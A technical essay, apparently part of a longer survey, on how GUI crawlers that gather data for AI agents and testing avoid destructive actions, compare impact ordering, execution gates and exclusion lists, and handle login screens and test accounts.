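A screenshot would help with some of these problems. Garkot and colleagues found the trees too sparse and noisy to generate task descriptions from and recommended combining them with screenshots, so their prompt for task descriptions includes images of the screen and the element. Their ordering prompt includes only the tree, even though a bad order can cause the crawler to delete someone's work, a more serious error than spoiling one training example with a bad task description.

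### Running without a model

GUIrilla uses its GPT-4 agents by default, but only if the person running it supplies an OpenAI key. Without one, the crawler processes the elements in a fixed order, which Garkot and colleagues do not specify, and types the same default text into every field. In the notes application, a crawler that simply followed the numbers in the table would open the Trash folder second and could press Empty Trash before it had looked at any of the notes. In another application, the same rule might leave every destructive control until the end. The outcome depends on the layout, which designers don't plan with crawlers in mind.

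A fixed order is free and repeatable. Two crawls of the same application from the same starting state should press the same buttons, which makes it much easier to find the one that caused a problem. A fixed order also keeps the contents of the screen on the machine, while the default mode sends the accessibility tree to OpenAI. In a notes application, that tree can contain the titles and text of the notes.

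For this reason, Garkot and colleagues recommend the fixed rules for regulated data. However, this means that the records that most need protection from a leak go through the mode that does not judge impact. A capable model running on the same machine would remove this trade-off, and they list local models for exploration as future work.

The paper also states that GPT-based reasoning significantly improves the safety of interactions, and refers to an appendix for a detailed comparison of the two modes. That appendix compares only the wording of task descriptions, in three examples, one of which contrasts "Open a media file" with a raw button name. A neighbouring appendix compares the crawler with a random one, but on coverage and speed rather than damage. The safety claim is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

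### Ordering for discovery

In most exploration research, crawlers order actions by what they might learn from them. The crawler in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, for example, prompts GPT-4o to order actions by how likely they are to lead deeper into the application and unlock new screens or features. Composite tasks, such as submitting a registration form, come before single clicks. Actions that leave the application, such as following an external link, uploading or downloading, come last.

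The paper's sample from GitLab, a website for managing software projects, shows how ordering for discovery differs from ordering by impact. GPT-4o lists ten possible actions on a page with a file open for editing. It puts the branch menu first, the settings second, editing the file sixth and opening the help pages last. The help pages come last because they don't unlock anything, but ordering by impact would put them first because reading them doesn't put data at risk.

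GPT-4o's ranking is only the second half of the procedure. The crawler first filters the candidate actions by novelty. For each one, GPT-4o writes a description of the screen it expects to see afterwards. The crawler converts the description into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the screens it has already visited:

novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any visited screen)

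If the expected screen closely resembles one on record, the novelty score is close to 0. A second novelty score compares the action and its screen with the action-screen pairs the crawler has already tried. On the current screen, the crawler keeps the most novel 30% of actions and from those picks the one that GPT-4o ranked highest.

Ordering actions from low to high impact suits GitLab well. A fresh installation shows very little until someone registers a user and creates a project, so a crawler that avoided consequential actions would never get past the first few pages. Replacing both the novelty filter and the ranking with random choice reduced the crawler's coverage after 2,000 steps by about 10%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because even with the full method one run in three did no better than simple baselines.

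In the notes application, the same rules would be dangerous. Sign Out scores high on novelty because it leads to a welcome screen and a login form unlike anything the crawler has seen. Upgrade leads to a payment page, and Share to a panel with other people's names. Actions that unlock new parts of an application often create, submit or buy something. The researchers could use these rules safely because they ran the crawler in a sandboxed copy of GitLab and disabled logging out wherever the crawler started logged in.

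A crawler that always prefers harmless links could also easily spend its two hours in documentation. A depth-first crawler in the same benchmark entered GitLab's enormous help section early on and did very badly, though it was not designed to be cautious.

*ScaleCUA* uses a simpler rule that needs no model. After each action, its crawler discards every interactive element that has the same text and nearly the same position as one in the previous screenshot, then chooses at random from the rest. If nothing new has appeared, it chooses from the older elements it has not yet tried. This stops the crawler from repeatedly clicking around the same navigation bar. The researchers also tried exploring with models such as GPT-4o and Claude, but found that the models followed similar paths and that the rule-based walk covered substantially more of the interfaces.

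This rule handles confirmation dialogs badly. When the crawler presses Empty Trash, two new elements appear, Delete and Cancel. Everything else in the window was there before, so the crawler ignores it and picks one of the two at random. The dialog is meant to make the user stop and think, but the preference for new elements directs the crawler to the Delete and Cancel buttons.

On Windows, *ScaleCUA* also removes controls whose names match a list of keywords, such as "close" and "save". The researchers say these controls might interrupt the task. The same filter could hold back "delete" and "send", at least where the labels are correct, though it was not introduced to protect data.

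*TreeCUA* (2026), another system for collecting training data, aims for variety. When a screen offers many actions, its model proposes candidates from distinct clusters of elements. In the notes application, that could mean one note from the list, one folder and one button from the toolbar, so the crawler quickly samples the range of available actions. But the crawler could also try Share or the trash can among its first three actions, because they belong to a small cluster of their own. *TreeCUA* notes that real operating systems can't reset to an arbitrary earlier state, which makes an early mistake of this kind hard to undo.

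The exploration prompt in *Learning to Adapt* (2026), a paper on self-improving web agents, goes furthest against impact ordering. It tells the model to choose an action whose function and outcome are "uncertain and unpredictable" and to explain why its effect is unknown. This is efficient for learning, because the model learns very little from a click with an expected result and may learn a lot from an unlabelled icon. But this crawler would press such an icon first, whereas a careful crawler would leave it until late because GPT-4 can't place it in GUIrilla's order without a label.

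The two aims are partly compatible. The crawler in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* already separates its novelty filter from its ranking, so a designer could keep the filter and rank actions by impact instead. The crawler would then choose the least consequential action that leads somewhere new. On the notes application's first screen, it would open the settings or one note and skip the other thirty-nine notes, since they all lead to the same kind of page. It would still have to judge impact from the same labels, and once it ran out of harmless actions that led somewhere new, only consequential ones would be left.

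## Is it enough to leave destructive controls until last?

Impact ordering only delays a destructive action. A crawler that saves Delete for last will still press it if it has time to finish the list.

Suppose a screen has 20 controls, one of them Delete, and all 20 stay available whatever the crawler presses. One crawler picks a control at random each time and may repeat itself. Each click has a 95% chance of missing Delete, so the probability that it has pressed Delete at least once after *n* clicks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The other crawler tries each control once, with Delete last.

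| Clicks | Random crawler has pressed Delete | Ordered crawler has pressed Delete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 19 | 62% | 0% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 40 | 87% | 100% |

After 19 clicks, the ordered crawler has tried 19 controls without pressing Delete, while the random one has tried about 12 different controls and has probably pressed Delete already. After one more click, the ordered crawler is certain to have pressed Delete, while the random one still has a 36% chance of having missed it. On average, the random crawler also first presses Delete on its 20th click.

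Leaving destructive controls until last protects data only if the crawl stops before reaching them. Garkot and colleagues' crawler stops after two hours by default, so it may never reach the end of its lists in a large office program, but it probably will in a small utility with three screens. A designer could tell the crawler to stop one control short of the end, but that amounts to blocking the control, which would be simpler to do from the start.

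### Last on this screen, early in the crawl

The calculation assumes a single screen. If each screen has its own list, a depth-first crawler can reach a dangerous control in Settings very early, like Sign Out in the notes application. If Settings is the third of the 20 controls and opens a page with six more, the last of which is "Reset all data", the crawler presses that button on its ninth click, with 17 home-screen controls still untried.

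A breadth-first crawler finishes the home screen first, so it reaches "Reset all data" much later. But it presses Delete on the home screen before it has tried any of the harmless controls in Settings. Neither traversal order puts the most consequential actions last across the whole application.

Depth-first crawling is common. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to map websites for AI agents. *Crawling AJAX-Based Web Applications through Dynamic Analysis of User Interface State Changes* (Mesbah, van Deursen and Lenselink, 2012) describes Crawljax, a depth-first crawler for websites that change their content without loading a new page.

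A single list for the whole application would solve the problem, but the crawler would have to keep returning to earlier screens. Crawljax does this with the browser's Back function when that works. Otherwise, it reloads the application and replays its recorded clicks, filling in any forms on the way. Mesbah and colleagues suggest using Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a graph, to reduce the number of clicks.

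The shortest path may still run through a Send button. Dijkstra's algorithm also works when edges have different weights, so a crawler could give every risky click a high weight and avoid the Send button whenever the state graph contains another route.

### One queue for the whole application

The crawler behind GraceBench keeps a single queue of this kind. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark to test how steadily AI agents operate phone apps, and they needed maps of ten apps, including TikTok, the shopping app Douyin Mall and the map app Amap. In their crawler, an AI model identifies the current screen and proposes actions, and a separate program, the harness, carries them out, keeps the records and applies the safety rules.

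Each crawl starts with a short reconnaissance, after which the researchers define a "value spine", the main path through the app. In a shopping app, it runs from search to a product to the cart. The crawler explores low-value settings pages only after covering the spine, so "Reset all data" would come late in the crawl wherever Settings appeared on the home screen.

The harness uses two scores. The first applies to each control on the current screen:

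*tap score* = 8 × clickable + 5 × labelled + 6 × *k* − 12 × risk

Here "clickable", "labelled" and "risk" are each 1 if true and 0 if not, and *k* is the number of high-value concepts in the control's label, such as search, playback, comments or filters.

The second score ranks the actions still waiting anywhere in the app:

*plan score* = 10 × *n* + *w* + 18 × swipe + 4 × up/left − 100 × risk − 80 × needs review − 15 × recollect

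The paper does not define *n*, but *n* appears to count high-value concepts, as *k* does. The priority weight *w* is 30 for a critical action, 20 for high priority, 5 for normal and −10 for low. Swipes get a bonus, which is slightly larger for swipes up or left. "Needs review" marks an action that failed a plausibility check, and "recollect" presumably marks a screen that the crawler has to record again.

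In a hypothetical example, a Search button and a "Pay now" button are both clickable and labelled. Search matches one high-value concept and has high priority, while "Pay now" matches none and has normal priority.

| Score | Search | Pay now |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | 8 + 5 + 6 = 19 | 8 + 5 − 12 = 1 |
| Plan | 10 + 20 = 30 | 5 − 100 = −95 |

The 12-point penalty almost cancels the 13 points that any labelled, clickable control receives, so "Pay now" scores well below an ordinary Help button, which gets 13. But the penalty is easy to offset. A button labelled "Subscribe for playback and comments" matches two high-value concepts, together worth 12 points, so it would tie with Help even if the harness recognised it as risky.

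The 100-point penalty is much harder to offset. Even if the model gave "Pay now" critical priority, the button would score −70, while a harmless low-priority tap would score −10. The button would have to match seven high-value concepts to rank above that tap.

Even so, an action with a score of −95 can still be chosen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe the queue as advisory, because the model makes the final choice after looking at the screen. If "Pay now" were the only action left, it would be at the top of the queue.

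### The execution gate

GraceBench's crawler therefore also has an execution gate, a check outside the model that prevents the crawler from carrying out certain classes of action. Every action the model proposes goes through the following steps:

1. The harness compares the action with a safety policy, using word lists and any risk information already attached to the action.
2. If the action violates the policy, the harness adds it to the state graph as a boundary edge, marked as risky and deferred. The map then shows that the action exists, but the crawler doesn't carry out the confirmation that would have the side effect.
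3. If the action passes, the harness checks whether it makes sense on the current screen. A button for choosing an episode belongs in a video player, for example, so the harness blocks it if the model has attached it to a list of search results.
4. If the action passes both checks, it joins the queue. The model selects one action from the queue, and the harness performs exactly one tap, swipe, text entry or step back before looking at the screen again.

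The word lists cover nine categories: payment, order submission, recharge (topping up a balance), withdrawal, authentication, authorization, external sharing, publishing, and changes to account assets. In the notes application, they would probably block the Upgrade, Sign Out and Share controls.

Deletion is not one of the nine categories. The harness might treat the forty notes as account assets and block the Empty Trash command, but Zhang, Liang and colleagues don't define that category or publish the words in it. The omission may not matter much in apps for watching videos or finding a restaurant, where people keep few documents, but it would matter a great deal if someone reused the list to crawl a file manager.

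The policy explicitly allows submitting a search and applying a filter. A search box is technically a form, so a blanket rule against submitting forms would block searches, and the core workflow in a shopping app starts with a search.

The crawl ends when the crawler has covered the value spine and the only actions left are risky, blocked by the gate, duplicate or low-value. Deferred actions are never resolved, and the harness can mark the rest of a branch as done without them.

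The 100-point penalty looks redundant because the gate in the published algorithm keeps actions that violate the policy out of the queue, which should leave no risky actions to rank. But the stopping rule refers to risky actions that remain in the queue, so the penalty may be there to keep deferred actions at the bottom. It is also a sensible backup if the crawler marks an action as risky only after queueing it.

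The gate is a stronger safeguard than ordering alone, because it keeps blocking any action it recognises as risky, however much time the crawler has. The appendix describing the gate doesn't report how many actions it stopped, how many of those were harmless, or how many risky ones got through, so its accuracy is unknown.

### Exclusion lists

*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft crawler that explores websites to produce training data, has a much simpler filter, contained entirely in a prompt. The prompt tells GPT-4.1 to list the short tasks a user could perform on a page and mark each one as allowed or not. The model must reject tasks that involve logging in or out, signing up, creating or changing an account, or paying. It must also reject anything on an advertisement, a pop-up or a modal (a dialog that blocks the rest of the page until the user responds). Viewing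 an account is allowed.

This filter adds almost no work, because the crawler has to query the model for a list of tasks anyway. But the same model proposes the tasks and marks whether they are allowed, and the paper describes no separate program that would catch a mistake. The model also marks tasks it has already seen as "not allowed", so the mark alone doesn't show whether a task is dangerous or merely repetitive.

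The prompt's list doesn't include deleting or publishing. In one of the paper's examples, the crawler finds the page for creating a forum, fills in a name and description, and presses Create. Faisal and colleagues ran the crawler on test copies of websites, where an extra forum does no harm, but on the real Reddit the forum would have been public.

The rule about modals may protect some data by accident. Many websites ask for confirmation in a modal before deleting anything, and a crawler that follows the rule would press Delete but then leave the modal alone. On a website that doesn't ask for confirmation, the first click would delete the data.

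Garkot and colleagues also state that their macOS framework avoids interfaces for authentication, payment and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs). Their published ordering prompt has a flag for login pages but none for payments, so it is unclear how the crawler recognises a payment page. Their list of things to avoid also omits deletion, as do the lists of forbidden actions for two other recent crawlers.

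Software testers had earlier thought of excluding destructive actions. In *User interface level testing with TESTAR*, Bauersfeld and Vos describe a tool that reads the accessibility tree and originally chose actions at random. In 48 hours of testing, it found 14 sequences of actions that crashed Microsoft Word. Bauersfeld and Vos add a way for testers to write short rules that define which actions the tool may perform, partly because a tester might want to leave out "hazardous" operations that delete or move files.

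The same version of TESTAR also replaces random choice with a learning algorithm that favours actions it has performed less often. The reward for an action is a large number if the tool has never performed it, and 1/*x* once it has performed it *x* times. An untried Delete button therefore has as high a reward as any other control on the screen, and only the tester's rules stop the tool from clicking it.

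Crawljax can be set to ignore certain elements, and Mesbah and colleagues give logout as the example. ZAP, a website security scanner with a crawler based on Crawljax, added a similar setting on 31 May 2023, according to its *Ajax Spider Add-on Changelog*. A sample configuration from ZAP also excludes a logout button. Logout may be the usual example because a scanner can't test much after signing itself out.

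The most complete list of elements to exclude is in the documentation for Invicti, another security scanner. *Exclude elements from scanning* recommends considering exclusions for logout buttons, delete buttons, submit buttons for irreversible operations, and forms that reset important settings. It also lists payment forms, account management and administrative functions. But users have to identify these elements on their own website and exclude them one by one.

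### What word lists miss

Any filter that matches text depends on the exact wording. According to ZAP's *AJAX Spider Context*, an exclusion based on an element's text needs an exact, case-sensitive match, so a rule for "Logout" would miss "Log out" and "LOGOUT". Users can instead identify the button by its position in the page's code or by one of its attributes, but they have to find the button first.

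A broader pattern can still miss some logout controls. Invicti's scanner can automatically exclude addresses that match a pattern containing various expressions for logging out and signing out. Invicti's *Logout Problems* warns that the pattern may not cover a page called "disconnect.php", in which case the scanner visits the page and logs itself out. Pressing a logout button that runs a script can also log the scanner out, because the pattern may have no address to match.

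Word lists also have to be in the right language. An option in Micro Focus's testing tool Silk Test uses a list of button names (Cancel, Close, Exit and Done) to close windows. According to the documentation, users should replace these words if the application's interface is in another language. A missing translation there would only leave a window open, but if an execution gate's list includes "Delete" and not the German "Löschen", the crawler could delete something.

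Icons are a bigger problem because many have no text to match. In Garkot and colleagues' audit, more than half of the elements had no description or a wrong label, so a filter that relied only on the accessibility tree would have no useful text to match for them.

In GraceBench, a missing label can raise a dangerous control's tap score. The labelled "Pay now" button scores 1. Without the label, it would lose the 5 points for having one, but if the harness then failed to recognise the button as risky, it would avoid the 12-point penalty and score 8. The model also sees a screenshot, so it may recognise a picture of a wallet or a trash can when the word list finds no match.

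Label matching also blocks some harmless actions. A filter that blocks any label containing "delete" would block the "Recently deleted" folder, which only displays old notes, and the "Undelete" button inside it.

The reverse approach is an allow list, where the crawler presses only the controls it recognises as harmless. TESTAR's rules can work this way, since the tester defines what the tool may do. An allow list is much safer when a control has no label, because the crawler leaves that control alone. But if the crawler needed both a correct role and a correct description, only 40% of the elements in the macOS audit would qualify, and it would still have to avoid the Delete buttons among them.

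Combining a gate with impact ordering helps when the two make different mistakes. If the gate's word list lacks "Discard", a language model ordering the controls will probably still put the Discard button near the end. The combination doesn't help with the trash can that a developer mislabelled "Show info". The gate lets it through and the model puts it near the front, because both rely on the same label.

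### What a blocked button costs

Blocking a control also hides everything behind it. If the crawler in the notes application can't press the trash-can icon and the Trash folder is empty, it may never reach the buttons for restoring a note or deleting it permanently. If it can't press Share, its map won't include the panel for choosing recipients or the settings for what they may edit.

It is hard to tell how much of the ten GraceBench apps is missing from the maps for this reason. The maps contain 3,116 observed transitions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues left out 83 observations whose destination they could not resolve, but they don't say whether any of the 83 resulted from the gate. They say the maps cover the apps only within the benchmark's declared task and safety scope.

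These gaps matter when the crawl is meant to produce training data for agents. If every crawler stops before the confirmation dialog, the data will contain few examples of such dialogs, and an agent may first encounter one in a real person's account. An agent that uses the map to plan its work also can't plan a route through screens the crawler never reached.

*ActionEngine* can repair such gaps later. Zhong and colleagues accept that their crawler may miss a dialog because it never activated the control that opens it. When an agent later runs into trouble because the map is wrong or incomplete, a component called the Patcher works out the next actions step by step and saves the correction to the map. A gated crawler could use the same method. The boundary edge for Delete would stay unresolved until a user asked an agent to delete something, and the agent would then record what happened.

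*ActionEngine*'s initial crawl, though, is far from cautious. According to the paper, the crawler's last phase executes every operation on the running website and repeats this until all of them pass. Another passage describes a milder check, in which the crawler only confirms that the buttons and fields exist and tries out the operations that read data. The difference matters because one of the paper's sample operations rewrites the user's profile text. The crawler mapped 1,082 operations on its copy of GitLab in about an hour and a half, for about $5. Running all of them would be fine on a copy but reckless on a company's real projects.

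Testers have the best reason to press Delete, because a crawler that never presses it can't find some serious bugs. An application may remove the wrong note, crash when the last one is removed, or have a Restore button that doesn't work. Bauersfeld and Vos want a set of actions small enough to speed up the search for faults but large enough to find them.

The earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms needs correcting here, because it counted skipping a control as a loss only if the control turned out to be harmless. For a tester, skipping Delete is a loss even though the control is destructive, because deletion is one of the functions under test. On a real account, losing a document can easily be worse than leaving deletion untested. On disposable data, losing the document does almost no harm, so the tester should press the button.

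In a test copy, leaving Delete until last is a good rule because the crawler can explore the notes while they still exist. Send and "Pay now" are different because a test copy connected to a real mail server or payment card still sends real messages and spends real money. A gate with separate categories, like GraceBench's, would let the tester permit deletion but block sharing and payment.

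## What should a crawler do at a login screen?

AutoSurfer and GraceBench's gate stop before logging in. Blocking the login can hide almost the entire application, while blocking most other risky controls hides only a dialog or a few screens. In *Combining Automated GUI Exploration of Android apps with Capture and Replay* (2019), Amalfitano, Riccio and colleagues ran Android's Monkey on the Twitter app for an hour. It reached four activities without a login and 14 more after the researchers logged in by hand.

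Random typing has practically no chance of getting past a login. A crawler can make up a well-formed email address and password, but they also have to belong to an account. Even if it knew the username, it would have to search about 209 billion possibilities to find a password of eight lower-case letters. At one guess per second, that would take 3,300 years on average.

Guessing passwords can also do damage, because many services lock an account after several wrong attempts. Burp Scanner, a security scanner for websites, has an option to submit invalid usernames, which can lead its crawler to account recovery pages. According to its *Crawl options* documentation, the crawler never deliberately tries a wrong password on an account the user has configured, to avoid locking it.

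After a crawler logs in, every click acts with the account's permissions. The 14 extra Twitter activities included functions for posting a tweet and sending a private message, and the Monkey pressed controls at random. The researchers compared activities and network traffic, which rose from about 1 MB to 380 MB, so an accidental tweet would have shown up only as a few more bytes of traffic.

### Gate GUIs

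Amalfitano and colleagues call a screen a "gate GUI" (graphical user interface) if a crawler needs a specific sequence of inputs to get past it. Examples include login screens, settings screens that require a working server address, and screens that require a valid QR code. Nayak and Kraus (2020), in *Session-Based Recommender Systems for Action Selection in GUI Test Generation*, later used the term for login screens and complicated forms.

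Transistor, an internet radio app, has no login, but a crawler needs the address of an audio stream to reach much of its code. The Monkey executed about 10% of the code on its own and 58% once someone had entered an address. This is the same coverage problem as Twitter's login, but it is much easier to solve safely, because a stream address only lets the crawler play the radio, while a password lets it act as the account holder.

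The crawler juGULAR recognises gates, such as login screens, and asks a person to get past them. To train its classifier, the researchers had 100 students explore 5,000 Android apps and label the screens. The classifier looks for words that are common on login screens, such as "forgot" and "password". In validation tests, it caught about 81% of login screens, and about 81% of the screens it flagged were logins.

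Half of the screens in those tests were logins, a far larger share than a crawler normally encounters. If only 5 of an app's 100 screens were logins, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 4 of them and also flag about 18 of the other 95, so most requests for help would be false alarms. The classifier found every gate in the researchers' later experiment with 14 apps, but they don't report the number of false alarms.

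When juGULAR first reaches a gate, such as a login screen, it pauses and notifies the user, who gets past the screen by hand while the tool records the taps. If the screen comes up again, the tool usually replays the recording. In the experiment it did so 80% of the time and otherwise kept exploring, so that a recording that no longer worked would not trap it.

With this feature on, the crawler's average coverage rose from 35% to 58% of activities and from 17% to 39% of lines of code. Some of the gain came from network settings rather than logins. The people spent less than 3% of the total time on the feature, about five minutes per app for three hours of crawling.

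How much a login helped depended on what was in the account. For OpenRedmine, a project management app, all the students used accounts without any projects, and activity coverage rose only from 25% to 31%. For mGit, an app for managing code, at least one student used an account with existing projects, and coverage rose from 30% to 80%. This creates a safety problem, because an account with real data lets a crawler explore more of the app but also puts that data at risk.

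### GUIrilla's two flags

GUIrilla relies on GPT-4 to recognise a login and set the "login_page" flag. One of the prompt's two examples is a login page, with three login elements followed by an account settings button, but the prompt doesn't define what counts as a login page. An otherwise usable window with a single sign-in button in the corner could reasonably be classified as a login page or not.

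When GPT-4 sets the flag, the crawler "pings a human", according to the project page. Garkot and colleagues don't explain how long it waits, what it does if nobody answers, or whose account the person should use. They also don't describe a way to detect logins without GPT-4, so a crawler running without a model may be unable to alert a human.

In their ethics section, however, Garkot and colleagues state that they avoid interaction with authentication interfaces. The two statements are compatible if the crawler stops at the login page and a person types the password. The software then never handles the password, but it does use the account afterwards. If "avoid" meant staying out of accounts altogether, the crawler would not need to call anyone.

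Other details are harder to reconcile with that statement. The prompt that supplies text during the crawl covers every text field and makes no exception for login forms, so GPT-4 could invent an email address. The prompts for writing task descriptions include "sign in" as an example of an account task, and sample instructions for typing a password and a verification code. The model uses those prompts only after the crawl, so they don't show that the crawler ever typed a password. The paper gives no count of flagged pages or completed logins, so it's unclear how often a person stepped in.

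### Excel without a spreadsheet

In at least one case, apparently nobody logged the crawler in. Garkot and colleagues were checking whether their training data overlapped with ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark they used to test their models, and found Microsoft Excel in both. Every Excel screen in their own data showed only the login flow. The crawler had never opened the main application, whereas all of the benchmark's Excel tasks are about using its functions.

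This was reassuring for the researchers, since the overlap could hardly have inflated their models' scores. But a model can't learn about formulas, charts or cell formatting from these screens. Excel still counts as one of the dataset's 1,108 applications, just like an application the crawler explored thoroughly. The paper doesn't report in how many other applications the crawler got no further than the login screen.

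The Excel data also make the ethics statement more puzzling. The dataset records the crawler's own actions, so ten screens of login flow suggest that the crawler clicked from one to the next. Perhaps it presses the buttons around a login but never submits credentials, which would fit a narrow reading of "avoid" and explain why it never logged in.

Garkot and colleagues suggest using accounts with "pre-filled user-generated content" in future work to improve their models' weak results in creative software. Such accounts would have helped with Excel too.

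### Four policies

The person running a crawl can choose between four policies for logins:

| Policy | Coverage | Human effort | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the login | Only what the application shows to strangers | None | Lowest, since there is no account to damage |
| Ask a person | High if the account has content | A few minutes per application, at unpredictable times | Depends on whose account the person uses |
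| Supply a test account | High if someone has filled the account | Creating, filling and maintaining accounts | The test account and anyone it can contact |
| Start from a logged-in session | High until the session ends | One login before the crawl | Highest if the session belongs to a real user |

**Skipping** the login screen works well for applications that are mostly usable without an account. The crawler should still look for a button such as "Continue as guest" or "Not now", because ignoring the whole screen would keep it out of an application that is open to anyone.

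**Asking a person** to log in can be quick for one application but takes much longer across a large dataset. At five minutes each, logging in to all 1,108 applications in GUIrilla's dataset would take about 92 hours. This is still far better than what Dynodroid, an earlier Android tool, required. According to Amalfitano and colleagues, someone had to watch Dynodroid's entire crawl to stop it at the right moment.

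A recording like juGULAR's also needs protection. The tool saves the person's input events to a file so that it can log in again, and anyone else with the file and access to the app could do the same. A person who types a password only into the login form may therefore still leave a usable copy of it in the file.

Having a person at the keyboard is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Someone who logs in and walks away has approved the login but sees none of the clicks that follow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, found that people working with an agent still fell for the manipulation. Some used up their attention guessing what the agent was trying to do. The study concludes that confirmations and takeover modes, in which the user temporarily takes control, are not enough on their own.

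Crawlers could adapt the rules for when an agent must hand control to the user. *Morae* (2025), a paper on agents that pause for users' choices, reproduces a safety prompt that requires the user to take over to complete a CAPTCHA. The prompt also forbids the agent from asking for credentials unless absolutely necessary, and requires confirmation before the last step of any task with effects outside the browser, such as a purchase or a deletion. The CAPTCHA rule applies to crawlers unchanged, but a crawler has no task and so no obvious last step, so it would need to judge an action's impact to know when to ask for confirmation.

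**Starting from a logged-in session** means the crawler never has the password and so can't leak it. The open session still lets the crawler send messages from the owner's account and delete the owner's files.

The session may also end early. ZAP (2023) warns users of its security scanner that handling authentication themselves is risky, since the scanner may press Log Out and continue without being logged in. Some applications may also log it out because its test requests look malicious.

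For most crawls, **a test account** filled with invented data is probably the best of the four options. It gives the crawler something to explore, and deleting a note harms nobody. The main drawback is the setup work, which is reasonable for a company that tests one product every day but a serious obstacle for researchers who want to crawl a thousand applications once.

### Test credentials in Google's services

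Google supports test accounts in both of its crawling services for Android developers. In a Robo test, the developer can provide a username, a password and the internal names of the fields to enter them in. Otherwise, the crawler can use a Google test account to sign in to apps built from standard Android components. Firebase creates one such account for each combination of project and app. It cautions developers to use only test accounts not associated with real users.

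If a Robo test can't find a field with the right name, it skips entering the text and continues crawling. A developer who renames the password field could therefore receive a normal-looking report on a crawl that never got past the login screen. The report lists the number of screens visited, so a sudden drop, such as from sixty to three, would suggest that the login had failed.

Google also crawls apps for several minutes when developers upload them to its Play store. According to Google's *Use a pre-launch report to identify issues*, developers have to provide credentials for the crawler to test what is behind a sign-in screen, unless the app supports signing in with Google. The company recommends creating a test account and advises against adding official credentials. Google can insert credentials only into standard Android fields, so the crawler can't get through a login that opens as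 a web page inside the app.

The test devices can't make purchases, which protects developers' money but also keeps the crawler from reaching anything behind a paywall. Google doesn't load sample files onto the devices either, so a developer who wants the crawler to find existing content has to publish a test version of the app with the files built in. For an app like OpenRedmine, where logging in to an empty account gave access to so little, building in content could matter more than supplying the password.

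### A search for sensitive screens

A login is one of the places where an agent or crawler might need a person. *GUI agent* (Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that searches for such places. The researchers want to build a dataset that engineers could use to teach agents to recognise sensitive screens and hand control to the user.

Their system starts with one recorded task in an app and runs in a cycle:

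1. A language model called the explorer proposes new tasks, describes the screens it expects at each step and gives each step a category.
2. A filter removes proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or to each other.
3. A separate agent carries out the remaining tasks in an Android emulator, which takes a screenshot after every action.
4. The researchers train the explorer on the results, with higher rewards for tasks that are new and involve sensitive steps.

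The prompt, which uses eBay as its example, lists the steps to look for: authentication, personal data, account management, buying products, and privacy or location access. The explorer labels each sensitive step with a category from a list, or with the general label "critic" if no category fits. It labels ordinary steps "not_critic". The prompt's list does not include deletion, although the paper's introduction gives deleting files as an example of an irreversible action.

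The reward combines three scores:

*reward* = *task novelty* × (*step novelty* + *category score*)

As published, the category score is 1 plus the share of sensitive steps. A four-step task with one sensitive step scores 1.25, and one with four sensitive steps scores 2. This is close to the opposite of impact ordering, because the system learns to prefer the screens that a careful crawler would leave until last. According to one of the paper's captions, the agent that carries out the tasks goes on to modify user-sensitive data. The emulator protects people's phones from these changes, but it can't contain a change to a live eBay account, and the paper does not describe the accounts involved.

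Nayak and colleagues ran three rounds of training. The explorer stopped producing many new tasks after 160 proposals in the first round, 100 in the second and 70 in the third, and the total reward fell from about 0.01 to 0.00001. The researchers interpret this as evidence that fewer sensitive tasks remained undiscovered. It could equally mean that the model was failing to find the ones that remained. The paper doesn't compare its results with an independent list of the app's sensitive screens, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

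The paper contains no rule for when a user should take over. The same model proposes the tasks and labels the steps, and the researchers don't report how accurate the labels are. A crawler could hand over at every screen with a sensitive label, but this would interrupt the user for viewing an address as well as for changing a password. The categories are a useful list of places to be careful, but someone would still have to decide which need a person and which the crawler can skip, and then test the detector.

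### Staying logged in

Once a crawler has logged in, it has to avoid logging itself out. Ape, for example, did so two minutes into its OneNote run. On a website, users have to exclude both the logout requests and the logout buttons (ZAP, 2025).

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed rules of this kind, including scripts that log the crawler back in, generalise poorly. A slow network or an app update can break a login script. Their system, VET, looks for the actions that got a tool stuck and disables them. In *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) object that disabling these actions probably leaves parts of the app untested.

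Xu and colleagues' tool helps the crawler after it gets stuck. If several screens in a row look nearly identical, the tool prompts a language model for an action that leads to a different screen, and this works about 73% of the time. On a login screen, the model might well find the guest button. But it can't supply a password it doesn't have, and because it is instructed to escape, it might press "Create account" instead.

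A more direct solution is to check regularly whether the session is still valid. ZAP can do this and log in again automatically if the user has configured it correctly. Burp Scanner saves a checkpoint whenever it confirms that it is still logged in. PortSwigger's *Automatically maintaining session during scans* explains that if the scanner later finds that the session has ended, it resumes from the last checkpoint. For a crawler, resuming this way would carry the same risk as any other replay, since a message sent after the checkpoint could go out twice.

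### New accounts and one-time codes

A crawler without an account could create one. Burp Scanner has an option to do this, which saves the tester from setting up an account before the crawl. This is mostly harmless on a company's own test site. On someone else's live service, the crawler would accept terms that nobody has read, and it could trigger a confirmation email to a stranger if the address it made up exists. A new account is also empty, so it may give access to very little.

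One-time codes block most of these arrangements by design. A test account with a fixed password isn't enough if the service also sends a code to a phone, and a recording like juGULAR's would replay an expired code. A person with the phone has to enter the code before it expires.

Google's *Requirements for providing login credentials for app access* applies when Google's reviewers need to log in to an app to check it for policy violations. Developers must supply reusable credentials that work from any location and bypass two-step verification and one-time passwords. Turning off a security check is acceptable only for an account that contains nothing but invented data.

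Developers can make this exception only if they control the login. One developer, whose apps use Dropbox for backups, described the problem in a forum post, *Google Play require reusable login credentials to review the app*. The developer had created a Dropbox test account, but Google's reviewer could not sign in, and Google rejected the app. Dropbox had apparently emailed a security code, which would also have stopped a crawler.

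### Permission dialogs

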